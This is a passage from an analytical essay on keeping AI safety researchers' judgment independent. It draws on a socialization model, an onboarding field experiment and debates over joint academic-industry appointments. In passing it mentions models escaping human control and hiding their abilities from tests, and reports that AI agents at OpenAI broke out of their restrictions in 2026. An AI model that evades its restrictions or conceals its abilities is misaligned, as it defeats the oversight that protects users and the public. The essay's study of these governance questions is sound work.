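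Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018) report a more damaging result in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*. They ran each setting 10,000 times and confirmed March's pattern for members who start with random beliefs. They then made members somewhat worse informed by overwriting 15% of each member's beliefs with errors, so that members started out right about 28% of the facts and wrong about 43%. The pattern reversed, and organizations with mostly fast learners did better. Those with mostly slow learners ended up right about only 17% of the facts, compared with over 70% when members started with random beliefs.

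The reversal happens because the code follows majorities. The code starts empty, so almost every member counts as better informed, and a slight lean towards error among members becomes a large one in the code. By the end of the second period, the code was wrong about 84% of the facts and right about 7%. Slow learners were then exposed to this bad code for a long time and gradually lost correct beliefs. With fast learners, everyone agreed sooner and fewer correct beliefs were lost.

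The two strategies did equally well when about 10% of beliefs had been overwritten, which means members started with correct beliefs on about 30% of the facts and wrong beliefs on about 40%. That is close to March's even split, so the case for slow socialization depends heavily on how well informed newcomers are. Safety researchers know more about AI than most people do, but on a question such as how soon a model could escape human control, nobody can say whether their errors outnumber their correct beliefs. If they all learned the same mistaken assumption in graduate school, a company that listened to them might adopt it.

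Other kinds of model give mixed support. Chanda and colleagues describe one by Lazer and Friedman (2007) in which people working on a complex problem did better in the short run but worse in the long run when their network spread information better, much as in March's model. But in a model by Posen and Levinthal (2012), where a single decision-maker chooses between familiar and unfamiliar options, faster change in the environment made it better to rely on what was already known. Chanda and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the lone decision-maker having no coworkers whose varied beliefs could help.

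### What the model leaves out

In March's model, the only drawback of slow learning is the time it takes. With p1 at 0.1, a member whose belief about a fact differs from the code's has only a 41% chance of adopting the code's belief within five periods. With p1 at 0.9, two periods give a 99% chance. If the company must decide on a launch in the fifth period, the slow learner will still lack much of what the company correctly believes. The model omits the stress, lost trust and departures that can follow from poor adjustment, so a company would have to weigh these against the advantage the model gives to slow socialization.

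The model also leaves out careers. Its members don't lose a bonus for being right about something unwelcome, and they never hide what they believe. In a real company, a researcher who keeps a correct belief but stops mentioning it contributes no more to the code than one who has given it up.

The model also leaves out power. The simulated organization copies whoever is best informed, but a real one may copy whoever is most senior, or may see that a dissenter is right and find it too expensive to agree. In the formula, this amounts to a low p2 for the facts the company least wants to hear. If p2 is 0.05 for such a fact, a lone dissenter's belief survives in 34% of cases under slow socialization and about 6% under fast socialization. With a p2 of 0.5, it survives in 91% of cases under slow socialization. Hiring people who conform slowly is therefore of limited use to a company that makes no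 effort to listen to them.

The organization must also be able to tell which members know more than it does. A company could score its researchers' predictions on smaller questions, but on the risk of catastrophe it might have to rely on their reputations, which partly reflect how much their colleagues already agree with them.

Members in March's model also never observe the world directly. The organization can only learn what some member already believes at the start or what a recruit brings in. Safety researchers, however, can run experiments. If experiments keep producing new disagreement, a company loses less by socializing people quickly, because a researcher who has given up a correct belief may rediscover it. But she has to be willing to run the experiment and take the result seriously.

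Finally, the model applies one socialization rate to all of a member's beliefs. But it is valuable for a new safety researcher to adopt the company's beliefs slowly only on disputed matters, such as how dangerous its AI models are and whether tests can detect the danger. A company could therefore teach practical matters as fast as possible and leave the disputed ones out of its onboarding programme.

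## Individualized onboarding: a field experiment at an Indian outsourcing company

A company can teach newcomers their jobs without teaching them to admire the company. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013), in *Breaking Them In or Eliciting Their Best?*, tested a mild version of this idea at an Indian outsourcing company. All the newcomers got the same job training. Some also spent an hour of their first day on their own strengths, while others spent that hour on the company's strengths.

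### The field experiment

The company, Wipro BPO, handles phone calls and online chats for other businesses, such as helping people buy airline tickets or set up printers. Indian call centres routinely lose 50 to 70% of their staff each year, and many of Wipro's agents burned out and quit within a few months of finishing their training. Callers are often frustrated, and employers often expect agents to adopt a Western accent and manner.

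New agents at Wipro start and train in batches of 15 to 25. After an orientation day, they spend two weeks on spoken English, about six weeks learning about their client, and another six taking real calls under supervision. Between November 2010 and January 2011, Cable and colleagues assigned whole batches to one of three groups, though they don't say the assignment was random.

The 408 newcomers in the usual group went through Wipro's normal onboarding, which focused on skills. The other two groups had the same onboarding plus the extra hour, and their agents each also received a badge and two fleece sweatshirts.

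In the strengths group (96 newcomers), a senior leader talked for 15 minutes about how working at Wipro would let newcomers express themselves. The newcomers then ranked 15 items by how useful each would be on a life raft, and considered how their choices might differ from other people's. Working alone, they wrote down three words that described them best, what was unique about them that led to their best work, and how they could repeat it in this job. They then used these answers to introduce themselves to their future work group. Their sweatshirts and badges carried their own names.

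In the pride group (101 newcomers), a senior leader and a star employee talked about Wipro's values and why it was an outstanding company. The newcomers wrote down what made them proud to join and discussed their answers. Their sweatshirts and badges carried the company's name.

Cable and colleagues counted how many newcomers had left the company by 30 May 2011, four to seven months after they started. They published the results as ratios between the groups, and the counts in this table are calculated from those ratios and the overall leaving rate of 55%.

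| Group | Newcomers | Left | Odds of leaving compared with the strengths group | Same odds after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths | 96 | 39 (41%) | 1 | 1 |
| Pride | 101 | 52 (51%) | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Usual | 408 | 244 (60%) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The adjustment allows for age, sex, previous experience, work site and client. The difference between the pride group and the usual group was small enough to be due to chance. The pride group got as much extra attention and as many sweatshirts as the strengths group, so these alone can't explain why the strengths group stayed longer.

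Wipro also supplied customer satisfaction scores, but only for one client and 97 agents. The average score was 61 out of 100. After adjustment, the usual group scored 10.5 points lower than the strengths group. The pride group scored 5.6 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How strong the field evidence is

The satisfaction result is weak. Before adjustment, the correlation between being in the strengths group and satisfaction was −0.03, so the group had no advantage. The 10.5-point advantage appears only after adjusting for the agents' age, sex, experience and work site, and with so few agents, different adjustments might have removed it.

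The retention result is stronger, but the groups differed from the start. The published correlations imply that the strengths group had about 14 months of previous work experience on average, compared with about 3 months for everyone else, and more experienced agents were less likely to leave. The adjustment covers experience, but groups that differ this much on a measured trait may also differ on unmeasured ones. Ninety-six people also make up only four to six batches, and one good trainer or unpleasant supervisor could affect a whole batch.

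The comparison most relevant to an AI company, between the strengths group and the pride group, is less certain than the comparison with the usual group. Without adjustment, a gap as large as 41% against 51% would arise by chance about one time in eight. The adjusted odds of 3.5 suggest a much stronger effect, but 43 of the 101 newcomers in the pride group went to a client that took nobody from the other groups, so only the remaining 58 can be compared with agents from other groups who had the same client. Cable and colleagues report that leaving out the 43 does not change the results.

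The effect is also surprisingly large for one hour. The odds of staying were 2.2 times as high in the strengths group as in the usual group, well above the average of 1.46 in the pooled field experiments on onboarding. Striking results from small experiments often shrink when someone repeats the experiment. The hour also combined private reflection with an introduction to future colleagues, so the agents may have stayed because they made friends sooner.

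The experiment tested the effect of affirming the identity newcomers arrive with. It did not test individualized onboarding in its usual sense, because all three groups trained together on a fixed timetable. Cable and colleagues argue that research on onboarding has long confused the two. Van Maanen and Schein thought an organization might deliberately build on what a newcomer brings, but Jones's questionnaire measures individualized onboarding as the absence of training, timetable and mentors. Studies that use it have therefore largely compared organized onboarding with neglect, so some of the lower turnover they associate with common onboarding may come from having any organized onboarding at all.

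### The laboratory study

Cable and colleagues ran a second study to find out why the hour worked. They recruited 175 students at a university in the northeastern United States to join a research team for a day, mostly to type survey answers into a spreadsheet. The students came in nine sessions, three for each type of onboarding, and read their instructions on a computer. One group read that the work would let them express themselves, answered the same questions as Wipro's strengths group, and designed a name tag. Another read about the team's values and achievements, wrote about what would make them proud to belong, and designed a team logo. A control group read a short description of the team and also designed a logo.

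The students earned $35 and could come back the next day to earn another $15. In the strengths group, 43 of 58 came back (74%), compared with 32 of 59 in the pride group (54%) and 32 of 58 in the control group (55%). Students in the strengths group also typed slightly more entries in half an hour (112, against 107 and 108) and made fewer errors. They were more likely to say they could be themselves in the job, and this difference statistically accounted for part of their better results.

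This study deserves much less weight than the field experiment, because Francesca Gino led its data collection. Simmons and his colleagues at the research blog Data Colada alerted Harvard to evidence of fraud in four studies that Gino had co-authored (Simmons, 2024, *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*). Harvard investigated, found that she had committed research misconduct, and revoked her tenure in May 2025 (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*).

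Gino denies the allegations and sued Harvard. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight of her claims (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). The judge did not decide whether she had committed misconduct. She has since asked him to reconsider her breach-of-contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

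Gino's co-authors cannot rule out that the data in this study are false, though misconduct in other studies does not prove that they are. Many Co-Authors is a site where researchers who published with Gino state who collected and held the data. Daniel Cable and Bradley Staats both say there that they never had the raw laboratory data. Cable also says he lacks the data needed to reproduce the published results, and Staats is not sure whether he has them.

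Both men say that Gino was not involved in collecting the field data. In a statement dated 6 November 2023, Cable wrote that Staats had led the collection and analysis, and that the co-authors have the data and have "replicated the results", meaning that they reran the analysis on the same data. They cannot publish the data because they collected them under a confidentiality agreement with Wipro. Readers therefore have to trust the co-authors, who have an interest in the paper's survival. A new experiment at another company, with random assignment and public data, would be far more convincing than a second analysis of the old data.

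Without the laboratory study, the paper still offers reasonable evidence that the strengths hour helped Wipro keep its staff, but no reliable evidence that self-expression was the reason.

### Whether such onboarding makes people more willing to disagree

Neither study measured whether newcomers would disagree with their employer. A call-centre agent who stays six months and satisfies her callers may agree with everything Wipro does. Cable and colleagues suggested that later research examine whether such newcomers change their roles, propose new ideas or take risks at work. For an AI company, their field experiment is mainly evidence that affirming newcomers' own outlook, while still training them properly, did not drive them away or make them worse at their jobs.

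The paper comes closest to measuring independence with a set of questions in the laboratory study, including whether students felt they had to conform to the team's way of thinking. On a seven-point scale, the pride group averaged 3.55, the strengths group 2.94 and the control group 2.86. If these numbers were trustworthy, they would suggest that praising the organization adds pressure to conform, but praising the newcomer does not remove any. An AI company could then get most of the benefit by dropping the speech about its mission.

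Affirmation could even make a researcher less independent. Cable and colleagues recommend it partly as a way to win employees' commitment. In the exercise, Wipro asked newcomers how they could use their strengths in the job, which assumes that the job is worth doing. A safety researcher who feels that the company appreciates her for who she is may find it harder to tell its leaders to stop.

Later research does connect authenticity, meaning acting in line with one's own beliefs and values, with speaking up. In *When Chinese Employees Speak Up*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2022) surveyed 182 employees of a manufacturing company and found that those who felt more authentic at work reported speaking up more (a correlation of 0.42). They then randomly assigned 122 other employees to write about a time when they had either been true to themselves or not. Afterwards, everyone read about two imaginary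 problems at work and rated how likely they would be to raise them. Those who had recalled being authentic averaged 4.15 on a five-point scale, and the others averaged 3.54.

Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than a survey. But people who have just described themselves as true to their beliefs will naturally want to give brave answers, and doing so carries no risk when the problem is imaginary. The experiment also had no neutral group, so perhaps authentic memories had no effect and inauthentic ones made people more timid. None of the studies by Liu and colleagues was about newcomers or onboarding.

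Other studies suggest that people speak up more once they fit in. *Who can afford to dissent at work?* (Ak, Turkmenoglu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 240 textile workers in Türkiye and found that the better socialized ones reported more dissent. One explanation is that employees learn over time when and how they can object without getting into trouble. But the evidence is poor. The correlation between socialization and dissent was 0.84, so high that the two questionnaires may have measured nearly the same thing. Factory managers also handed out the forms, which may have affected how willing workers were to report disagreement with management.

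*Voices of Loyal Members* similarly reports that employees who identified more strongly with their organization spoke up more and that their managers rated them more highly for it. Employees who identified less gained nothing by speaking up. If AI companies work the same way, a researcher who identifies less with her company may keep her doubts but have less reason to voice them, and the company would then gain little from socializing her slowly.

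But these surveys mostly measure how readily people speak up rather than whether they challenge anything important. A loyal employee may complain every week about a slow test and never ask whether the company should release the model. A study of safety researchers would need to count objections that could delay a launch separately from suggestions that would make it go more smoothly.

### The danger of leaving newcomers to themselves

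If a company cancelled a researcher's onboarding to protect her judgment, she would depend on whoever sits nearby instead. Ak and colleagues note that newcomers lack information about both the work and the people, and that they get much of it from insiders. Suppose a new evaluator sits next to the engineer who built the safety filter she is supposed to test. He is friendly and knows where everything is, so within a month she has learned most of what she knows about the filter from him, including his opinion of which failures don't matter.

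A shared programme would at least have introduced her to other people. She would also have known that she was hearing the company's official position, whereas a newcomer can mistake a neighbour's opinions for facts about the job. In a cohort of twenty, someone else might have admitted to the same doubts.

Uncertainty can make this worse. Cable and colleagues accept that a newcomer left to learn the job without guidance might invent new ways of working, but they think she is more likely to be uncomfortable. They cite research in which people who wanted to reduce uncertainty were biased against creative ideas.

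Unstructured entry may benefit the company as a whole, because if ten researchers each pick up the views of a different neighbour, their mistakes will differ more than if all ten had absorbed the same presentation. But the neighbours work for the same company and eat lunch together, so the benefit may be small, and each of the ten would still have lost some independence.

The objection is convincing against neglect, but not against a programme planned around each researcher. Such programmes take more of the company's time than a shared one, because someone has to arrange each one separately.

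### What it could look like for a safety researcher

An AI company could copy some elements of such a programme from documented practice in other kinds of work. Wipro gave the newcomers in its strengths group complete job training along with the hour on their own strengths. Employers also commonly assign mentors and have newcomers meet their managers on the first day.

The remaining elements are proposals that none of the studies above tested. One is for the researcher to write down her views before she joins, ideally before she applies. She might record how likely she thinks someone is to break the company's safeguards within three months of the next release, which test result should stop a launch, and whether the company should be building such models at all. She would give a copy to someone outside the company, such as a former supervisor, so that she couldn't quietly revise it. Her manager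 should not see it, or she might write what a manager would like to read.

She would reread the document after three, six and twelve months and write down what had changed each view that was different. "I saw the results of 40 attempts to break the filter" is a good reason. If she can't name any evidence, she may have absorbed the view from colleagues. People are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so this works better alongside scored predictions. A person who has put an opinion in writing may also defend it long after she should have dropped it.

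The company could also let her see evidence before she hears colleagues' interpretations. In her first month, she might read the raw records of a past safety test and write her own assessment before reading the team's. If the two differ, the team learns something from a view it hasn't yet influenced. This is probably the easiest of the proposals to carry out, and it doesn't require anyone outside the company to see confidential material.

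Another proposal is for the researcher to spend regular time, perhaps half a day a month, with people who think the company is making a serious mistake. She couldn't tell them much, but she could listen and check whether she can still state their case in a way they would accept. The company shouldn't choose these critics, and they shouldn't all be her friends. Half a day a month is only about 2% of her working time, and she spends the rest with colleagues, so nobody should expect this to cancel out their influence.

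She could also have two mentors, one in her team to help with practical matters and one outside it to discuss the disputed questions. The second would have no stake in the team's launches and no say in her pay. Someone from elsewhere in the company could see the same confidential evidence but would share her employer, while someone from outside the company would be more independent but would often have to advise her without knowing the facts. If most of her work is secret, the mentor inside the company is probably more useful, and the critics can supply the outside view.

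Writing down her views might take a day, the three reviews half a day each, and the meetings with critics six days a year. That is about eight and a half working days, or under 4% of her first year, not counting the mentors' time.

A company could test whether the programme works by having each researcher, six months after joining, review a launch report with a serious planted flaw, and recording whether she objects in front of the people who want to launch. If 30% of researchers with common onboarding objected and 60% of those with individualized onboarding did, the study would need about 42 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A team that hires twenty researchers a year would need more than four years to recruit both groups, so several companies would probably have to run the test together.

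## Joint university and company appointments

A joint appointment with a university would give a safety researcher a second employer and put her outside the company for at least a day a week, much more time than monthly meetings with the company's critics take. When computer scientists debated such appointments in 2018, they worried mostly about students and open research, but much of what they said also applies to a safety researcher's judgment.

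### The 2018 dispute over dual affiliation

In 2018 Facebook was hiring professors to split their time between their universities and its AI research lab, an arrangement it called dual affiliation. It had at least a dozen by September, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). In a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters", Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht and his coauthors David Forsyth and Alexei Efros argued that the practice harms students and holds back research and innovation.

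That conclusion depends on three premises, and others in the field gave reasons for each at the time. One is that a company and a university want different things from the same person. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon told Axios that an academic might study how social media changes the way people think, while the company running the network might ask whether people who post sad things use it for longer.

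Another premise is that the company's demands tend to take priority when they conflict with the university's. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, spent 80% of his time at Facebook. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, said specialists in autonomous systems could earn three to five times their university pay at a tech company (Matthews, 2018, *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*). Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Uber's chief scientist, was about to move to San Francisco because of the growing demands of his Uber job.

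The last premise is that nobody makes up for what the university loses. Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington called the recruitment of top faculty a tragedy of the commons because it reduces the supply of new experts that companies also need.

LeCun had already defended the model that July in an announcement for Facebook (2018). He wrote that the company's part-time professors continued to teach, advise students and publish, and that many professors of medicine, law and business work in a similar way. Facebook was also giving millions to the schools it hired from. LeCun told GeekWire that the company hired only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive about IP". Jitendra Malik, a Berkeley professor who spent most of his time at Facebook, said that its researchers chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected badly on the company.

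The two sides also differed over how to divide the week. LeCun spent 80% of his time at the company and 20% at the university, though he has said that younger professors usually spend most of their time at the university. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed an even split. Every critic Axios interviewed would have preferred companies to fund more academic research, but researchers would then still receive company money, as grants instead of salaries.

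LeCun had a reasonable answer to the worry that companies would empty university departments, but he said less about conflicts between the two employers' interests, which matter more for safety. Facebook was also paying Malik when he gave his assurance, and publishing an unflattering result is much easier than telling an employer to withdraw a product.

### What a second post could protect

The most obvious protection is a second salary. Suppose that a full-time company job pays four times as much as a full-time professorship, which is the middle of Moore's range, and that each employer pays in proportion to the researcher's hours. Suppose also that the university takes her back full-time if the company job ends. In the table, a full-time professor's salary is 1.

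| Share of time at the company | Total pay | Share of pay from the company | Fall in pay if the company post ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.0 | 67% | 50% |
| One half | 2.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Four fifths | 3.4 | 94% | 71% |

A full-time company researcher with no other post would, on leaving, lose all her pay until she found another job. A joint appointee would keep her university salary but still lose at least half her income, not counting any shares. Financially, Etzioni's split protects her better than LeCun's, and spending only a third of her time at the company would protect her better still.

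Tenure gives joint appointees a secure university job to fall back on. Asterisk's *Saving Academics from Themselves* describes academics as people who give up a lot of money for a guarantee that nobody can tell them what to do. Professors who insist on keeping tenure when they join a company may therefore already be unusually independent, so if joint appointees turn out to be more outspoken than other staff, the joint appointment may not be the reason.

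LeCun's career partly fits the theory. He became a professor at New York University in 2003, joined Facebook (now Meta) in 2013 and left in 2025, according to Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun*. While still at Meta, he argued publicly that scaling up large language models would not produce superintelligence. But he called the head of Meta's superintelligence effort "inexperienced" only after he had left, as Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) reports. He was also one of the most famous people in the field and could start his own company, so tenure may have made little difference to him, though a less famous professor would need it more.

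University colleagues could protect a researcher's independent judgment. If her company team has stopped worrying about a kind of test failure, a university colleague may ask her why, and she would need a reason that persuades someone who was not at the team's meetings.

Universities also expect professors to publish, which gives a professor grounds to ask for publication rights before she signs a company contract. Her academic colleagues may notice if she stops writing about a subject.

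### How the protection can fail

A professor's duty to publish is a limited safeguard, because she can meet it with papers on other subjects. If the company blocks her paper on a flaw in its newest model, she can still satisfy her university by publishing on the theory of neural networks. Her university contract also does not release her from confidentiality about what she sees at the company.

When Matthews asked DeepMind whether it restricted what joint appointees could publish, its spokeswoman did not answer. Matthews also asked to interview three Oxford professors who worked there, but the spokeswoman instead sent a statement from Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, who had wondered before joining whether he would still be free to speak to the press. After a year, he said, "so far, so good". Ghahramani said that Uber's norm was openness, with exceptions for commercially sensitive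 information, which at an AI company may well include the results of safety tests.

Academics who depend on a company for data can face similar limits without being employees. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the misinformation researcher Joan Donovan told Canadian parliamentarians about contract clauses that let Facebook read research before publication and judge whether it met the company's privacy standards. She also described a Berkeley researcher with a Facebook grant who got a call from the company after saying something critical. A company has at least as much control over its own staff as over these outside researchers.

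Owning company shares weakens the protection that a second salary provides. A half-time researcher loses as much from a fall in the share price as a full-time colleague with the same number of shares. If she returns to a tenured university post but keeps her shares, she could still lose money by writing a critical paper.

Tenure guarantees a salary but not access to a frontier model or the computers to run one. In 2024 Harvard's Kempner Institute was assembling one of the largest computing clusters in academia, while Meta planned to buy 350,000 of the same processors, according to The Harvard Crimson's *‘Hyped Just About Right’*. A professor whose research depends on a company's models would have to change her subject if the company dismissed her. Anja Bechmann, who studies social media at Aarhus University, similarly warned Matthews that once academics can get Facebook's data only by working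 with the company, it can in effect choose the questions and the research team.

The professor also has reason to stay on good terms with the company for her students' sake. Some of them will want jobs there, and she writes their references. Farnam Street's *Can one person successfully play different roles* includes the remark that public criticism is less helpful when faculty act as their students' advocates in the job market. Milanfar, in *The Prestige Flywheel*, argues that professors with a second post at a big tech company offer students the company's connections and problems to work on in place of their own time. If she falls out with the company, her students also lose those connections and problems.

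The university may not be very independent of the company either. When DeepMind recruited seven Oxford academics in 2014, three of whom remained professors at Oxford, Google gave their departments a "significant seven-figure sum". Moore had no second job at the companies he was talking about, but he told Matthews that he would not publicly criticize a particular company unless he knew it was doing something really bad, because a complaint could damage a bigger relationship. Joint appointees who hope for blunt criticism of their company from university colleagues may find that those colleagues have their own reasons to hold back.

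### What universities require

University rules deal mainly with time, students and intellectual property. UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) describes one of the more developed schemes, at the University of Washington's computer science school, where 19 of the 75 tenure-track faculty also worked for companies such as Google Cloud, Meta and NVIDIA. After two years of ordinary leave, a professor can spend up to a third of her time at a company indefinitely, or up to half for four years, subject to annual review. After the four years, she must cut back to a third or resign half of her university post. Students who work with her on company business get an additional faculty adviser.

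A professor who resigned half her post would have considerably less protection. On the table's assumptions, losing her company job would then take her from 2.5 to 0.5, a fall of 80%. A rule that protects the university from absent staff can therefore make its staff more dependent on the company.

UT Austin's *External Appointments for Tenured Faculty* allows a university share between 20% and 80%. The professor must disclose her outside work, file a plan for mentoring her students and sign an addendum to her contract. The university approves the arrangement for up to two years at a time. Once she reaches the limit, one way to renew her eligibility is to return full-time for two years. This could benefit her department and also help keep her judgment independent, since she would be working among people who aren't employed by the company.

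The Max Planck Society, Germany's large network of basic research institutes, does not allow joint appointments. Its president at the time, Martin Stratmann, told Matthews that it wanted to set its own rules and rely on its own ethics councils. A ban avoids the conflict, but it would force a safety researcher to give up either their university post or their access inside the company.

None of these schemes requires a company to let professors publish what they find about the safety of its models. Professors disclose their financial interests to the university, so the public may never learn whether a professor who has called a model safe holds shares in the company that made it.

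### Three people with both kinds of post

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, does safety research under a joint appointment. In spring 2024 he went on leave to work at OpenAI, and since autumn 2025 he has worked part-time at both under the Catalyst Professorship, a Harvard scheme for senior faculty. According to Harvard University's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* (2026), he works at OpenAI on safety and alignment, meaning how to make AI systems act as people intend. He has also taught a course on AI safety at Harvard.

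Barak's web page names OpenAI in its first sentence and lists his academic funders, including US government agencies and a private foundation. Neither his page nor Harvard's announcement gives his pay, the split of his time, any shares he holds or OpenAI's rights over his papers. Harvard University's *Guidelines for Managing Faculty Research Portfolio During Leave of Absence* (2024) tell faculty who reduce their hours to work for a company to consult their school's conflict-of-interest officials about any plan they need for managing conflicts. If Barak has such a plan, publishing it would let readers of his safety papers judge it.

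Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, oversees safety at OpenAI without being on its staff. He chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to Syzov (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. A commenter under Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) quotes an agreement with California's attorney general that lets the committee halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds.

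Kolter is a full member of the nonprofit's board only, and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Nearly all the other directors sit on both. His position separates him from the people responsible for the company's profits, although the nonprofit also holds a large stake in the company. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their restrictions. By early September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the incident, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about what he thought. He may have pressed hard in private, but outsiders who hoped that having a professor as chair would tell them more had learned nothing from him about the incident.

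Paul Christiano's terms are clearer. He joined Kolter's committee in September 2026 while also working as a senior adviser at the US government centre that evaluates frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he will stay out of all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI in his government job. In reply to a question under his statement, he said he holds no OpenAI shares. A professor with a company post could disclose recusals and shareholdings just as briefly.

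Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in October 2026. The trust can appoint a majority of the company's board and advises its leaders on risk. Less than three weeks earlier, Harvard had announced that he was stepping down as senior adviser on generative AI to its Faculty of Arts and Sciences. In that role, he had helped obtain access to models including Anthropic's Claude. He remains a professor and still sits on the faculty's committee on generative AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). The article mentions no rule requiring him to leave the room when the committee discusses Anthropic's products. He referred the newspaper's questions to Anthropic.

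Stubbs's university salary should make it easier for him to oppose Anthropic's leaders, and he may need to. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the company's planned stock market listing to put more pressure on its unusual governance. However, not all trustees have stayed separate from the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of Harvard's highest governing body, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become an Anthropic executive.

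### Evidence that affiliation shifts judgment

A conflict of interest may change what a professor believes as well as what she says in public. Farnam Street quotes the abstract of a paper that tested both public statements and private judgments. In those tests, affiliation with an interested party easily influenced people's judgments, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. If that holds for safety research, a right to publish would not be enough to keep a professor's judgment independent, because her opinion may have changed before she starts writing.

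Harvard Medical School warns its faculty that even an unpaid job at an outside company can create an allegiance that affects their judgment. Samsa (2020) proposes that institutions worry when either the time or the money is large enough to risk dual loyalty. A professor who spends four days a week at an AI company would be a concern on both counts.

Medical researchers have studied industry ties for much longer than computer scientists have. Drug studies paid for by the manufacturer favour its product more often than studies with other funding. This does not prove that money changes researchers' minds, because a company can produce the same pattern with honest scientists by choosing a weak rival drug for the comparison, leaving disappointing trials unpublished or paying only for trials it expects to succeed.

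The drug evidence therefore applies only partly to joint posts. Like a drug company, an AI company can choose which tests to run and which results to release, and a professor on its staff may have no more control over this than a doctor running a sponsored trial. But the doctor can finish the trial and move on, whereas a joint appointee returns to the company every week, has friends there and may own part of it. These ties probably influence her beliefs more than a single grant would. She also sees more of the evidence than a sponsored academic usually does, and may view the company more favourably because of what she has seen. We therefore can't infer from the size of the effect in drug trials whether the effect on her is larger or smaller.

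LeCun was right that medicine has long allowed people to hold both kinds of post, but medicine is an awkward precedent. A research letter by Timothy Anderson and colleagues found that 16 of 17 US drug companies had a leader of a medical school, hospital or health system on their boards. Community Catalyst's *Ivory Tower or Gold Bazaar* reports that the companies paid these leaders $300,000 or more on average, and describes the same problem of serving two masters that Recht and his co-authors did. James Williams, a former Google strategist, told Matthews that academics who depend on tech firms were not yet as careful about such conflicts as drug researchers were.

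Comparing joint appointees with "independent" academics would also be difficult, because so many academics in AI have some tie to industry. Industrial researchers contributed 21% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2020, up from 9.5% in 2005, according to AI100, a long-running Stanford study. A better test would follow the same professors over time, along with others who turned down similar posts. Researchers could ask readers who didn't know the authors or dates to rate how dangerous each paper makes current models sound, then compare the ratings from before and after the job offer.

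### What a half-present colleague costs

A company that shares a safety researcher with a university gets less of her time, and the loss to its work may be more than proportional. If she needs six months of full-time work to learn how the company works, she might need a year at half-time. She also misses half the informal conversations, and the company may make a launch decision on a day when she is teaching.

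March's model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. In the earlier example of fast socialization, a true belief held by only one member survived in 53% of cases. If a half-time post halves the rate at which she adopts the company's views, from 0.9 to 0.45, the belief survives in 69% of cases. But if the company also learns from her half as fast, at 0.25 instead of 0.5, the belief survives in only 43%, less often than if she worked there full-time. Her distance helps the company only if it makes a special effort to hear from her, for example by scheduling safety reviews for the days she is in.

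Joint appointments also reduce the time faculty give the university. If all 19 of Washington's joint appointees spent half their week at companies, the school would lose the equivalent of nine and a half of its 75 professors. Lazowska, who had lamented the drain of talent in 2018, defended the scheme in 2024, arguing that "having half a faculty member is better than having zero". He reported no significant problems, but his school depends on the scheme to keep its staff.

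Joint appointments at competing companies may also strain relations between university colleagues. Grohsjean and colleagues (2024), in *When colleagues compete outside the firm*, found that club teammates who had played against each other for their national teams collaborated less the following season. If one professor in a department works for OpenAI and another for Google, they might likewise become more guarded with each other, and each would then lose a colleague who could have challenged her judgment.

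A researcher with a joint appointment has two sets of meetings and two employers who each think she gives them too little time. DeepMind appealed to Shanahan partly because it offered the chance to do research full-time without other academic duties. A professor who takes a joint post for that reason may keep her title and office but rarely see the university colleagues who were supposed to keep her independent.

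These drawbacks are easiest to tolerate in research that takes months and ends in a paper, such as work on whether tests can detect a model that hides its abilities. A professor could do this research two days a week, with publication rights in her contract and no shares in the company. She would be a poor choice as the only person who can object to a launch, because she may be away when the company makes the decision.

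## Time-limited secondments and the pull of the next job

A researcher on secondment keeps her post at a university, nonprofit or government institute while she works full-time at an AI company, and returns to that post after a year or two. Like a joint appointee, she has two employers, but she works for them one at a time, so she won't be away teaching when the company decides on a launch.

### What a fixed term might change

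Like a joint appointment, a secondment gives a researcher a job to fall back on and colleagues outside the company to answer to. The end date further protects her independence, because her next promotion depends on people at her home institution. She also spends less time at the company than a permanent hire, so she has fewer chances to pick up its outlook.

How much a shorter secondment helps depends on when people change their minds. As an invented example, suppose a researcher has a 10% chance each quarter of giving up a particular belief that her new colleagues reject. Her chance of still holding it is 66% after one year and 19% after four. But newcomers may change most at the start, when they depend most on their colleagues. If the risk is instead 30% in each of the first two quarters and 5% in each later one, her chance of still holding the belief is 44% after one year and 24% after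 four. A one-year limit therefore protects her much less if most of the change comes early.

People may also side with the organization where they spend their days, whoever pays them. And a secondee who likes the company may start hoping for a permanent job there.

### National officials at the European Commission

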